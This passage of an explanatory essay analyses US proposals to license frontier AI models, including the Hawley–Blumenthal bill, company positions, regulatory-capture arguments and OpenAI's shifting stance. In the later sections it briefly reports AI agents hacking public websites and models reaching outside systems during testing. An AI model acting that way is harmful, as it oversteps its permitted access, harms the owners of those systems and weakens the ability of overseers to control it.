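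| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's duty | Register, and maintain programs for risk, testing, data and incidents | Take part in federal testing; hand over code, data and weights on request |
| Power to refuse a release | Implied | None if the developer cooperates |
| Penalty | Not specified | At least $1 million a day |
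| State attorneys general | Possible shared enforcement | No role |
| Lawsuits by victims | Private right of action; no Section 230 protection for AI | Not included |
| Public information | Public database of models and incidents | Classified testing; reports to developers and Congress |
| Staff conflicts of interest | Strong rules | No specific rules |
| Export controls | Limits on transfers to adversaries | Not included |
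| Duration | No end date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it |

The bill covers far fewer models than the outline. GPT-4, the only model the senators named in 2023, falls well below the bill's threshold and would be exempt, as would most or all facial-recognition systems. For the largest models, however, the government would get much better evidence. A developer could have met the outline's conditions by running its own testing program, whereas the bill would let federal testers examine a model's weights, making the government less dependent on the company's own results.

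Choosing the Energy Department has some practical advantages. Its national laboratories, some of which already work on nuclear weapons, have powerful supercomputers and many scientists with security clearances. They could run classified tests before a new agency had hired any staff.

The Energy Department is an odd choice, though, given the nuclear comparison. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 because of that conflict, gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave the development of nuclear technology to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later. The department now promotes AI as well, and in July 2025 it chose four of its own sites for AI datacenters. If Congress wanted a regulator without an interest in the industry's growth, it would have reason to use the independent body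 that the senators proposed in 2023.

Chemical Facility Security News also pointed out that the bill provides no new funding. At the rates in the earlier example, ten reviews a year would cost about $45 million, and the department would have to take the money and staff from its other work. Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill two years after he warned about agencies without resources. He may have expected Congress to fund the program separately, which is common, but the bill does not authorize a particular sum or let the department charge developers.

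### Where the bill stands in late 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Cruz, who blocked the senators' Section 230 bill in 2023, chairs the committee.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2026, pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In their letter, they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems, and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections, and Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

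Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Under that bill, the government could stop the release of some of the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed reporting by Reuters. The negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government and who would run the safety tests. They were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

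A power to block releases comes closer to a license than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, because the government could stop a model on the basis of its dangers. Unlike with a license, a developer would not need to wait for approval, so the government would have to notice the problem and act first. The senators had published no text by the middle of September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

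In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed relying mainly on private auditors. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) described their June draft, under which developers would publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and independent organizations would audit them under the Commerce Department's supervision. The two later introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. These audits resemble the ones Altman had described to Kennedy, but no license would depend on them.

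In October, Anthropic pitched its own draft bill, which would leave the final decision to a judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the draft would let Commerce ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had reason to care about that, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A developer with an unclear test result might have to wait for a license, but under this draft it could keep selling its model unless Commerce persuaded the judge.

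Hawley had returned to the lawsuits he suggested to Altman in 2023. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that at a hearing on September 30, 2026, he rejected letting AI companies write their own regulations. Soon afterward he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reported that the bill would make developers liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. State attorneys general could sue to block violations, the kind of role that the 2023 framework had only proposed considering. The bill would punish companies after a failure but would not require them to get permission beforehand.

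The Associated Press' *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews* (2026) reported on November 20 that the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and make datacenters pay for the energy they use, the first major action by Congress since the midterms. Hawley was one of two Republicans who voted against it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then expire, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to introduce theirs again.

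## Which companies backed licensing, which opposed it, and why

Among the leading American AI companies, only OpenAI and Microsoft clearly endorsed a federal license for frontier models in 2023. At a Senate hearing in May, IBM also called for regulation but wanted different rules, and Google published its own alternative three days later.

OpenAI and Microsoft were also too closely tied for their endorsements to count as independent. Altman told senators in written testimony that Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, after investing in 2019 and 2021, and that the deal gave OpenAI supercomputers as well as money. Microsoft was the only outside company to receive the weights of OpenAI's most powerful models. Altman stressed that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and the two companies competed for some customers. But Microsoft was OpenAI's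 largest investor and would have profited from most rules that helped OpenAI.

Microsoft proposed a license for datacenter operators in May. In June, OpenAI, whose computing provider was Microsoft, told NTIA that licensing computing providers could be "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement".

### IBM and Google wanted to use existing regulators

IBM's Montgomery called her company's approach "precision regulation". According to the Tech Policy Press transcript of the May hearing, Congress would set stricter rules for riskier uses, define which uses were high-risk, and require companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI and to assess the effects of high-risk systems. She told Senator Coons that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that she did not want to delay action on present harms.

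Senator Graham summed up the position of IBM's Christina Montgomery as "IBM says we don't need an agency", but she later softened it. When Senator Booker asked whether she could imagine needing a nimble, specialized agency like those that regulate cars, she answered, "Oh, absolutely." IBM had taken a firmer position by September, when it published three principles for AI law, one of which was that Congress should support open innovation instead of a licensing regime.

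Google's position was close to IBM's. Its white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that governments direct the regulators of each sector to update their existing oversight to cover AI, in a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the white paper on May 19 in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023).

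In its June comment to NTIA, Google wanted a "hub-and-spoke approach" rather than a "Department of AI", as Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* reported. Under the hub-and-spoke approach, a central agency such as NIST would inform the regulators of each sector.

Under Google's plan, the Food and Drug Administration would handle a diagnostic program and banking regulators would handle an automated loan decision, each with technical advice from NIST. These agencies know their industries and could start without a new law. But NIST writes standards and has no power to stop a product, and the sector regulators would mostly deal with a model after it was in use in their field. No regulator would be responsible for examining a general-purpose chatbot before release, even if it could help people make a pathogen, and Altman and Microsoft wanted the license for that case.

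Many other businesses leaned the same way as Google and IBM. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, told NTIA in June that it favored risk-based rules that filled gaps in existing law. IBM's Montgomery had served on the Chamber's AI commission, which helps explain why the Chamber's position is similar to IBM's.

### Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen

Anthropic came closest to joining OpenAI and Microsoft in backing licensing. In its comment to NTIA in June 2023, it recommended that developers register large training runs with the government in advance and that testing by outside experts be required before models are released. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on July 25, when he told Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee that new models should have to pass demanding safety tests, including tests by third parties and the government's national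 security experts, before the public could use them.

Amodei did not present his proposal as a license, but it would have kept a model off the market until it passed testing, and whoever decided whether it had passed would have held much of the power of a licensing agency. If he is counted for that reason, there were three supporters. One could also leave him out and count two, because he did not specify who would make the decision and said less than Altman had about revoking permission.

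Meta had the most to lose from a license on release because it was the largest company publishing the weights of its language models. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question how the company had let the first version of Llama leak. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and, with some limits, use commercially. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, became the best-known opponent of licensing within a large company. In an October interview with the Financial Times, he said that regulating research and development would be counterproductive, and accused the companies asking for it of seeking regulatory capture (control over their regulator or its rules) in the name of safety. LeCun often spoke for himself, but his view matched Meta's practice of releasing its models' weights.

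Nvidia's Dally was open to licensing AI services in high-risk sectors, but he dismissed the fears behind a frontier license. Nvidia sold chips to nearly every AI developer, so a rule that reduced the number of developers training large models could have left it with fewer customers.

The venture investor Marc Andreessen fiercely criticized licensing in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they made money when legal sellers closed. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers were AI chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a small cartel of suppliers and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He wanted the large companies to build as fast as they could without any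 such protection.

Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in young AI companies that licensing might have slowed down. But it had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, so the policy he attacked might have raised the value of one of its holdings.

### How a license could protect the companies that asked for it

Senators warned about regulatory capture in May, before LeCun and Andreessen did. Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Marcus answered that it could look active while accomplishing little, and burden small companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it". Hawley preferred lawsuits because of a similar distrust of agencies. Blumenthal, who favored an agency, also warned that rules could help large companies grow and shut out competitors.

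Licensing can protect an established company through both the costs and the delays it imposes. In an earlier example, the fee for reviewing one model was $4.5 million. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, so the fee would have added less than 5% to the training cost. For a rival that could train a comparable model for $20 million, the fee would have added more than 22%.

The wait for approval could matter more. Suppose a new company has 50 employees who cost $400,000 a year each, and its first model needs a six-month review. The company must spend $10 million on staff during the review, with nothing to sell. An established company can keep selling its last model while it waits for approval of the next, and it may already employ lawyers and testers who know what the agency expects.

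Even without corruption, a licensing agency might come to depend on the established companies. Its staff would need to learn about frontier models from the people who build them, and some would hope to work for those companies later. If the agency wrote its tests around the practices of OpenAI and Microsoft, a competitor with a different but equally safe design might have trouble passing.

Microsoft could also have gained as one of the world's three largest cloud providers, because its proposal would have required developers to use licensed datacenters. Small cloud companies might have struggled to meet the security standards, and developers would have needed a license to run their own machines. Some of these developers, and some customers of the small cloud companies, would probably have gone to Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

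Booker worried about concentration even without a license. He pointed out that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, and asked Altman whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in it. He said that fewer companies at the frontier meant fewer to watch carefully, but that consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. His answer makes sense for a safety regulator, which can inspect five developers more thoroughly than fifty, but a competition regulator would worry about having so few. Marcus said that letting a few companies shape people's beliefs, using data that nobody else could see, risked "technocracy combined with oligarchy".

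### Replies to the charge of capture

Altman told Welch that the pressure "should be on us," on Google, and on the few other companies in the lead. He said one of the main dangers of regulation was that it might impose a burden OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not. Earlier in the hearing, he had asked for an exemption for less capable models.

The exemption only partly addresses the objection. It would have protected start-ups while they stayed well behind OpenAI, but a start-up that began to catch up would have crossed the threshold and needed a license just as it became a serious competitor.

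In June, OpenAI made a better reply to the suspicion that it wanted licensing to keep out rivals, although it did not present it as one. It suggested licensing only models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. If an agency had accepted GPT-4 as safe, a start-up could have built a model as capable as GPT-4 without a license, while OpenAI would have needed one for GPT-5. A company that mainly wanted to keep out rivals would have had little reason to propose this.

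Congress might not have kept that rule, though. Two equally capable models can differ in safety if only one reliably refuses dangerous requests, and an agency that noticed this would probably have wanted to review both. OpenAI also offered the idea as something developers "could" be required to do, in a paragraph that left most of the design open.

Another reply is that Altman was sincerely worried. At the hearing Blumenthal quoted Altman's February 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman wrote it some ten months before he and others founded OpenAI. In a second post the following month, he argued that governments should regulate the development of such systems, so he favored regulation before he had an AI company to protect. Marcus, a frequent critic who sat beside Altman at the hearing, told the senators that Altman's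 sincerity about his fears was "very apparent."

Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. This weakens the idea that he expected to profit personally, but a chief executive can want his company to win without owning shares. He said in late 2024 that he had a tiny indirect stake through an old investment fund. By then Marcus had changed his mind, writing in the Guardian in August 2024 that Altman had probably played him and the Senate.

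Sincerity about AI's risks also does not explain which companies backed licensing. On May 30, 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies took three different positions on regulation. Judging by the table, a company's commercial interests predict its position somewhat better.

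| Company | Commercial position in 2023 | Likely effect of a frontier license | View of a frontier license |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sold the best-known model | Cost and delay, but also for challengers | For |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's largest investor; major cloud provider | Possible gain in cloud customers | For |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer with much less money than OpenAI | Mixed | For mandatory tests; no license by name |
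| Google | Frontier developer and cloud provider, catching up with ChatGPT | Mixed | Preferred existing regulators |
| Meta | Released model weights | Could have ended its release strategy | Against, in LeCun's statements |
| IBM | Sold AI and governance software to businesses | Little gain | Against by September |
| Nvidia | Sold chips to most developers | Fewer buyers | Against the reasons for it |

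Google's position does not fit the simple theory that big companies want licenses to crush small ones, since Google had a large cloud business and the money to pay for any review. It fits a narrower theory, that the leading company wants licenses and companies trying to catch up do not. But that theory was easy to devise after seeing the companies' positions, and seven companies are too few to test it properly.

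Opponents of licensing could also profit from the rules they favored. A week before the hearing, IBM announced software to help businesses govern their use of AI, the kind of software companies would need if Congress required impact assessments.

### What would tell the motives apart

Economic interest and sincere concern predict the same words in a Senate hearing. They predict different behavior in some other situations.

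A company that wants licensing to protect it from competitors would probably resist terms that remove that protection, such as fees that rise with a developer's revenue or a ban on favoring its own cloud service. A company mainly worried about danger would probably accept those terms if they got the law passed. These expectations were not tested in 2023 because there was no frontier licensing bill for companies to support or oppose in detail.

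Internal documents would be better evidence, especially anything executives wrote about how a license would affect competitors. Public lobbying records help less. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, but American law requires companies to list the issues and bills they lobbied on, not their positions.

One can also look at whether a company argued privately for weaker rules than it supported in public, and whether it accepted limits before any law required them. OpenAI's record in 2022 and 2023 contains some evidence on both questions.

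### OpenAI in Brussels

In June 2023, Time magazine published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. They showed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 over the draft EU AI Act. The most important was a seven-page paper that the company sent in September of that year.

The draft law placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a compliance assessment before sale. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that could have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. OpenAI thought a separate duty to label such content was enough.

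In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties instead of treating them as high-risk by default. Other companies, including Google and Microsoft, had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference. OpenAI told Time that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the draft law had since changed a great deal.

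Altman's support for licensing may be consistent with OpenAI's paper. OpenAI sent it before releasing ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, and the paper discussed a system far weaker than the ones Altman wanted to license. A company can coherently say that GPT-3 needs no special rules and that a much more powerful successor does. Altman made a similar point to Hirono in May 2023.

Altman's comments that month are harder to reconcile with his testimony. On May 24, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The European draft by then covered models like GPT-4. It would have required OpenAI to assess risks and disclose information about its training data, but not to get a regulator's permission before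 releasing a model. So Altman was objecting to an actual draft law that demanded less, in this respect, than the American one he had praised in outline. He could reasonably have objected to how the duties were written, and OpenAI faced them immediately, on products it was already selling.

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, let outsiders report weaknesses, and help users recognize AI-generated content. They also promised to publish their models' abilities and limits, study social risks such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined on September 12.

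The White House commitments included much of what Altman and Microsoft had wanted a license to require. But no agency would examine a model before release or have the power to block it. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

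Many of them applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market in July 2023, such as GPT-4, so no company had to change how it sold an existing model.

Companies that disagreed about licensing signed the same voluntary commitments, so their disagreement had little to do with testing itself. Google and Meta accepted testing before release as long as they decided what to do with the results. The signatures are weak evidence of how committed OpenAI and Microsoft were to a license, since a company could make voluntary promises whether it supported a license or hoped to avoid one.

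How well the companies kept their promises is more informative. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored them on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, though a low score may mean that a company kept its security measures private, which is sometimes sensible. OpenAI's score is some evidence that it took testing and disclosure more seriously than most. The overall average is evidence for Altman's original argument that companies would need a legal requirement.

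### Altman's reversal in 2025

In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would not have required a license. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government. Anthropic, which had pushed successfully for amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the revised bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

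OpenAI's reason was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, and a company that operates nationally can reasonably want one set of rules. By March 2025, though, OpenAI was not asking for a federal license either. In its advice to the Trump administration on a national AI plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and AI developers, along with relief from state laws.

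Altman testified in the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. When its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe and require the government's prior approval for AI, Altman said it would be "disastrous". The European law does not require developers of general-purpose models to get a regulator's prior approval, but the license Altman had described to Kennedy two years earlier would have.

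Both of Altman's answers are somewhat weaker evidence of his views because the senators asking had invited him to agree with them. Graham, who wanted a license, did so in 2023, and Cruz, who opposed one, did so in 2025. Altman had already raised the concern behind his 2025 answer at the first hearing, though he gave it less weight then. When Welch asked about the perils of an agency, the first one Altman named was slowing American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

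Neither a wish to keep out competitors nor a fear of powerful models explains Altman's change of position by itself. OpenAI had more reason to want protection from competitors in 2025, when Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had narrowed its lead. Fear of powerful models should have increased his support as the models improved, and two months after the hearing OpenAI released its first model that it treated as a possible aid to making biological weapons. A possible defense is that a license which delayed only American companies had become more dangerous than no license, but Altman could have raised that concern in 2023, when he instead told Durbin that American power over chips made international standards workable.

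Microsoft also changed its emphasis. In 2023 Smith told Blumenthal that licensing was indispensable in some high-risk cases. In a January 2025 blog post on American AI, he warned that the country could not afford to slow its companies with heavy-handed regulation. When he testified beside Altman that May, his main concerns were electricity, skilled workers and exports.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2026

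OpenAI moved back toward mandatory rules in 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, proposed that the government evaluate the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the tests once it had enough staff and expertise. Developers would also have to hire outside auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect their model weights.

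Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI also objected to relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper", a description that fits the agency Altman had proposed to Kennedy.

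None of the 2023 proposals had specified what would happen if the agency missed its deadline. OpenAI now proposed that the developer could then release the model without penalty. If Congress gave CAISI 60 days for each evaluation, CAISI had enough staff to finish two in that time, and four companies submitted models in the same week, two models could be released untested. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critical markup of the blueprint, made this point about staffing, arguing that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with them. It contrasted the requirement with another framework, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

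Some readers approved of OpenAI's blueprint because it stopped short of a license. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the plan reasonable. Ball thought the plan would not turn into a licensing regime because a civilian agency would do the testing, mostly without classified methods.

The blueprint does provide for enforcement after the fact. OpenAI wrote that companies should face "enforceable consequences" if they failed to meet their transparency, reporting and safety obligations, and it opposed blanket legal protection for developers whose models caused severe harm. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from running frontier systems that had skipped a recognized evaluation. That ban would matter much more to companies that wanted government contracts than to those that sold to consumers.

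OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed as steps toward a national standard. A single standard would spare OpenAI from following several sets of rules, but if Congress passed a weak one, states could not make up for it.

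Lehane (2026) made a stronger appeal on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. The rules would cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support, and said recent jumps in capability had changed the company's position.

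The call does not include licensing. Lehane did not use the word, and for the details of a federal law he referred readers to the June blueprint, which rules out government approval. He came closest when he called for governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Such a bar could work like a license condition if an official had the power to enforce it, but he did not propose giving anyone that power. Elsewhere, the post leaves it to OpenAI to judge when a system is too dangerous and to stop.

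Lehane said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have written it differently. He did not say whether OpenAI would accept a power to block unsafe models, which Cruz and Klobuchar were then negotiating.

He also wrote that federal rules should avoid "entrenching incumbents" and should not become a way to restrict open models. He borrowed these points from critics in 2023 such as Andreessen and LeCun, who had accused companies like OpenAI of wanting rules that would do both.

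OpenAI had several reasons to want a law by then. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the appeal to incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers had reached outside systems during testing, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Investors would probably prefer predictable federal rules to a different set in each state, and a company whose agents had broken into another firm's systems might prefer a law it had helped to write. OpenAI's proposed law would require it to test its models and report such incidents, but would still let it release a model against the advice of the government's testers.

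## The political conditions that made the endorsements possible

Commercial motives help explain why OpenAI and Microsoft offered to accept a license, but not why senators from both parties welcomed the offer or why this happened in 2023. Several conditions that favored regulation had existed for years. Altman had called for it in 2015, the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, and senators had long been criticizing social media executives. The timing depends on changes since the previous autumn.

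### Attention after ChatGPT

Public attention had changed the most. Hawley said at the May hearing that the subcommittee could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 adults in late January, two months after ChatGPT's release, and found that 60% had heard of products like it. The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI was 35%, up from 12% in 2015. On the morning of the May hearing, another Senate committee was holding a session on AI in government, and Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, went back and forth between the two.

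This attention brought senators to the hearing, but of the thirteen who speak in Tech Policy Press's transcript, only Graham and Welch argued for a license in their questions. Durbin and Booker favored an agency but did not say that it should license anything. Others raised different concerns. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked how songwriters would control and profit from the use of their work. Klobuchar described a tweet ChatGPT had written for her office about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, which sent voters to a made-up address. Padilla asked about languages other than English.

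Without ChatGPT, there would probably have been no hearing, and few senators would have noticed Altman's offer. But the attention ChatGPT drew could just as easily have led to a copyright law or a ban on fake campaign advertisements, so it does not explain the choice of a license.

### Regret over social media

Senators from both parties said they had acted too late on social media. Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. Coons said that Congress had "demonstrably failed" to regulate social media companies. Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. The week before, his committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online.

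Graham gave an example of the effects of Section 230. A mother tells a social media company three times that people are using its app to bully her child, the company does nothing, the child commits suicide, and the family cannot sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't wanna do that again".

Regret over Section 230 explains the senators' hurry well, but it explains licensing less well, because the obvious remedy for Section 230 is to let people sue. Graham connected the two by listing three ways to protect consumers (statutes, courts and agencies) and choosing an agency. Hawley shared the regret but preferred lawsuits. The September framework included both remedies, so its sponsors, Blumenthal and Hawley, did not have to choose.

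Altman tried to distinguish OpenAI from social media companies. He told Klobuchar that the comparison was tempting but wrong, because ChatGPT helps one user at a time write something. He told Hawley that OpenAI had no advertising business and would even like people to use its product less, because it was short of chips. (He later told Booker that he "wouldn't say never" to advertising.) These answers probably helped him with senators who blamed advertising for much of the harm social media had done.

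Senators' regret over not regulating social media did not guarantee that a law would pass. Blumenthal had cited the Kids Online Safety Act, his bill with Blackburn, in his opening statement. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### A chairman and a ranking member who agreed

Blumenthal and Hawley, the chair and ranking member of their Senate subcommittee, agreed on legislation as well as hearings. In most subcommittees, the two leaders can work together on hearings while disagreeing about legislation. Without Hawley's support, the September framework would have been a Democratic proposal when Republicans controlled the House, and it would have drawn much less notice.

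Hawley, unusually for a Republican, distrusted large technology companies as much as any Democrat on the panel, and he opened the May hearing by asking whether AI would serve the liberty of the American people or "the power of the few". Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who worked on AI with Schumer, said he had joined that effort largely to make sure Congress did not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* that some members of Congress worried more about overregulation and others more about the risks of AI, often along party lines.

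The partnership explains why a bipartisan licensing outline existed, but it also made Republican support look broader than it was. The two senators could not have brought the outline to a vote without the rest of the Judiciary Committee, and probably the Commerce Committee, which later received their 2025 bill and did not act on it.

### Executives asking for rules, and the privacy precedent

Durbin called the May hearing "historic" because companies were asking for regulation. He said many senators had built careers on the idea that the economy would thrive if government got out of the way. Altman's request made licensing easier to support, especially for Republicans, who could back a new agency without appearing to attack an American industry. Graham asked Altman why he was "so willing to have an agency" and seemed pleased that they agreed.

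Executives had asked for regulation before 2023. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in the *Washington Post* in March 2019 that the internet needed new rules, including on privacy. That September, 51 chief executives from the Business Roundtable, among them the heads of Amazon and IBM, asked Congress for a national privacy law. Coons told IBM's Montgomery at the May hearing that Congress had failed to deliver a data privacy law "even though industry has been asking us".

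Privacy is a useful comparison because Congress got much further with it than with AI licensing:

1. Companies asked for a federal law, partly because California had passed its own in 2018.
2. Members of both parties wrote a detailed bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act.
3. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2.
4. The bill stalled. California's leaders objected that it would override their state's law, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak.
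5. In 2024 Cantwell and the Republican who chaired the House committee tried again with a new bill. House leaders opposed it, and the committee canceled its vote that June.

The disputes over the privacy bill were mainly about whether federal law should override state laws and when people could sue. Both questions also apply to AI. Hawley wanted a right to sue from the beginning, and OpenAI later asked for a federal law that would override state rules. The parties could not settle these questions for privacy after years of work, even with a finished bill and industry support in principle, so the requests from OpenAI and Microsoft were a poor guide to whether Congress would pass a licensing law.

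Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal described industries that tell Congress they are "all in favor of rules, but not those rules", and then object to every rule. He sensed that this time the willingness to accept rules was "genuine and authentic", but he could not test it because there was no bill for Altman to object to.

### Letters, the White House and Europe

On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and a system for auditing and certifying models. Hawley brought up the letter at the hearing. Marcus, who had signed it, told him that about 27,000 people had signed and that the pause would apply only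 to systems like a future GPT-5.

Nobody on the panel would defend a literal pause. Blumenthal said that the world would not wait, and Booker said "nobody's pausing". Marcus said that he had signed the letter calling for a pause to draw attention to the problem. Altman argued that nobody would know what to do after the six months ended, and that audits and safety standards mattered more than the length of a pause. A license based on such standards fell between stopping development and leaving companies alone. The letter probably made licensing look more moderate than it would have a year earlier, even though most of the senators who spoke did not mention the letter.

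The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its one-sentence statement on extinction on May 30, too late to explain the first endorsements. Altman had testified two weeks earlier, and Microsoft's paper had come out five days earlier. The statement may have encouraged senators over the summer, but the five headings of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework do not include extinction or loss of control.

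On May 4, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic at the White House, and President Biden joined them briefly. The companies then knew that the administration expected something from them, and 12 days later Altman brought proposals to the Senate. But the meeting cannot explain the preference for a license, because Google also attended and proposed using existing regulators. Its more direct result was the voluntary commitments of July, which required less of companies than a license would.

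European lawmaking added urgency. "Europe is ahead of us," Blumenthal said in May. "We need to be in the lead." The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on June 14, although it did not agree on a text with the member states until December. But the European draft was mostly about uses of AI and their risks. Montgomery called it "very consistent" with IBM's approach, so a senator who wanted to copy Europe had more reason to agree with IBM than with OpenAI. Jalonick and O'Brien also found some Republicans wary of following Europe at all.

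### What pollsters asked

Most Americans told pollsters in 2023 that they wanted the government to regulate AI, though the polls differed in their questions and answer choices. In January, Monmouth asked whether people favored or opposed a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices. In July, YouGov polled for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that advocates measures against catastrophic risks from AI. Its question about licensing is the most relevant to the Senate proposals, and the table gives it in the institute's paraphrase. In September, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), pollsters asked whether people would support or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence".

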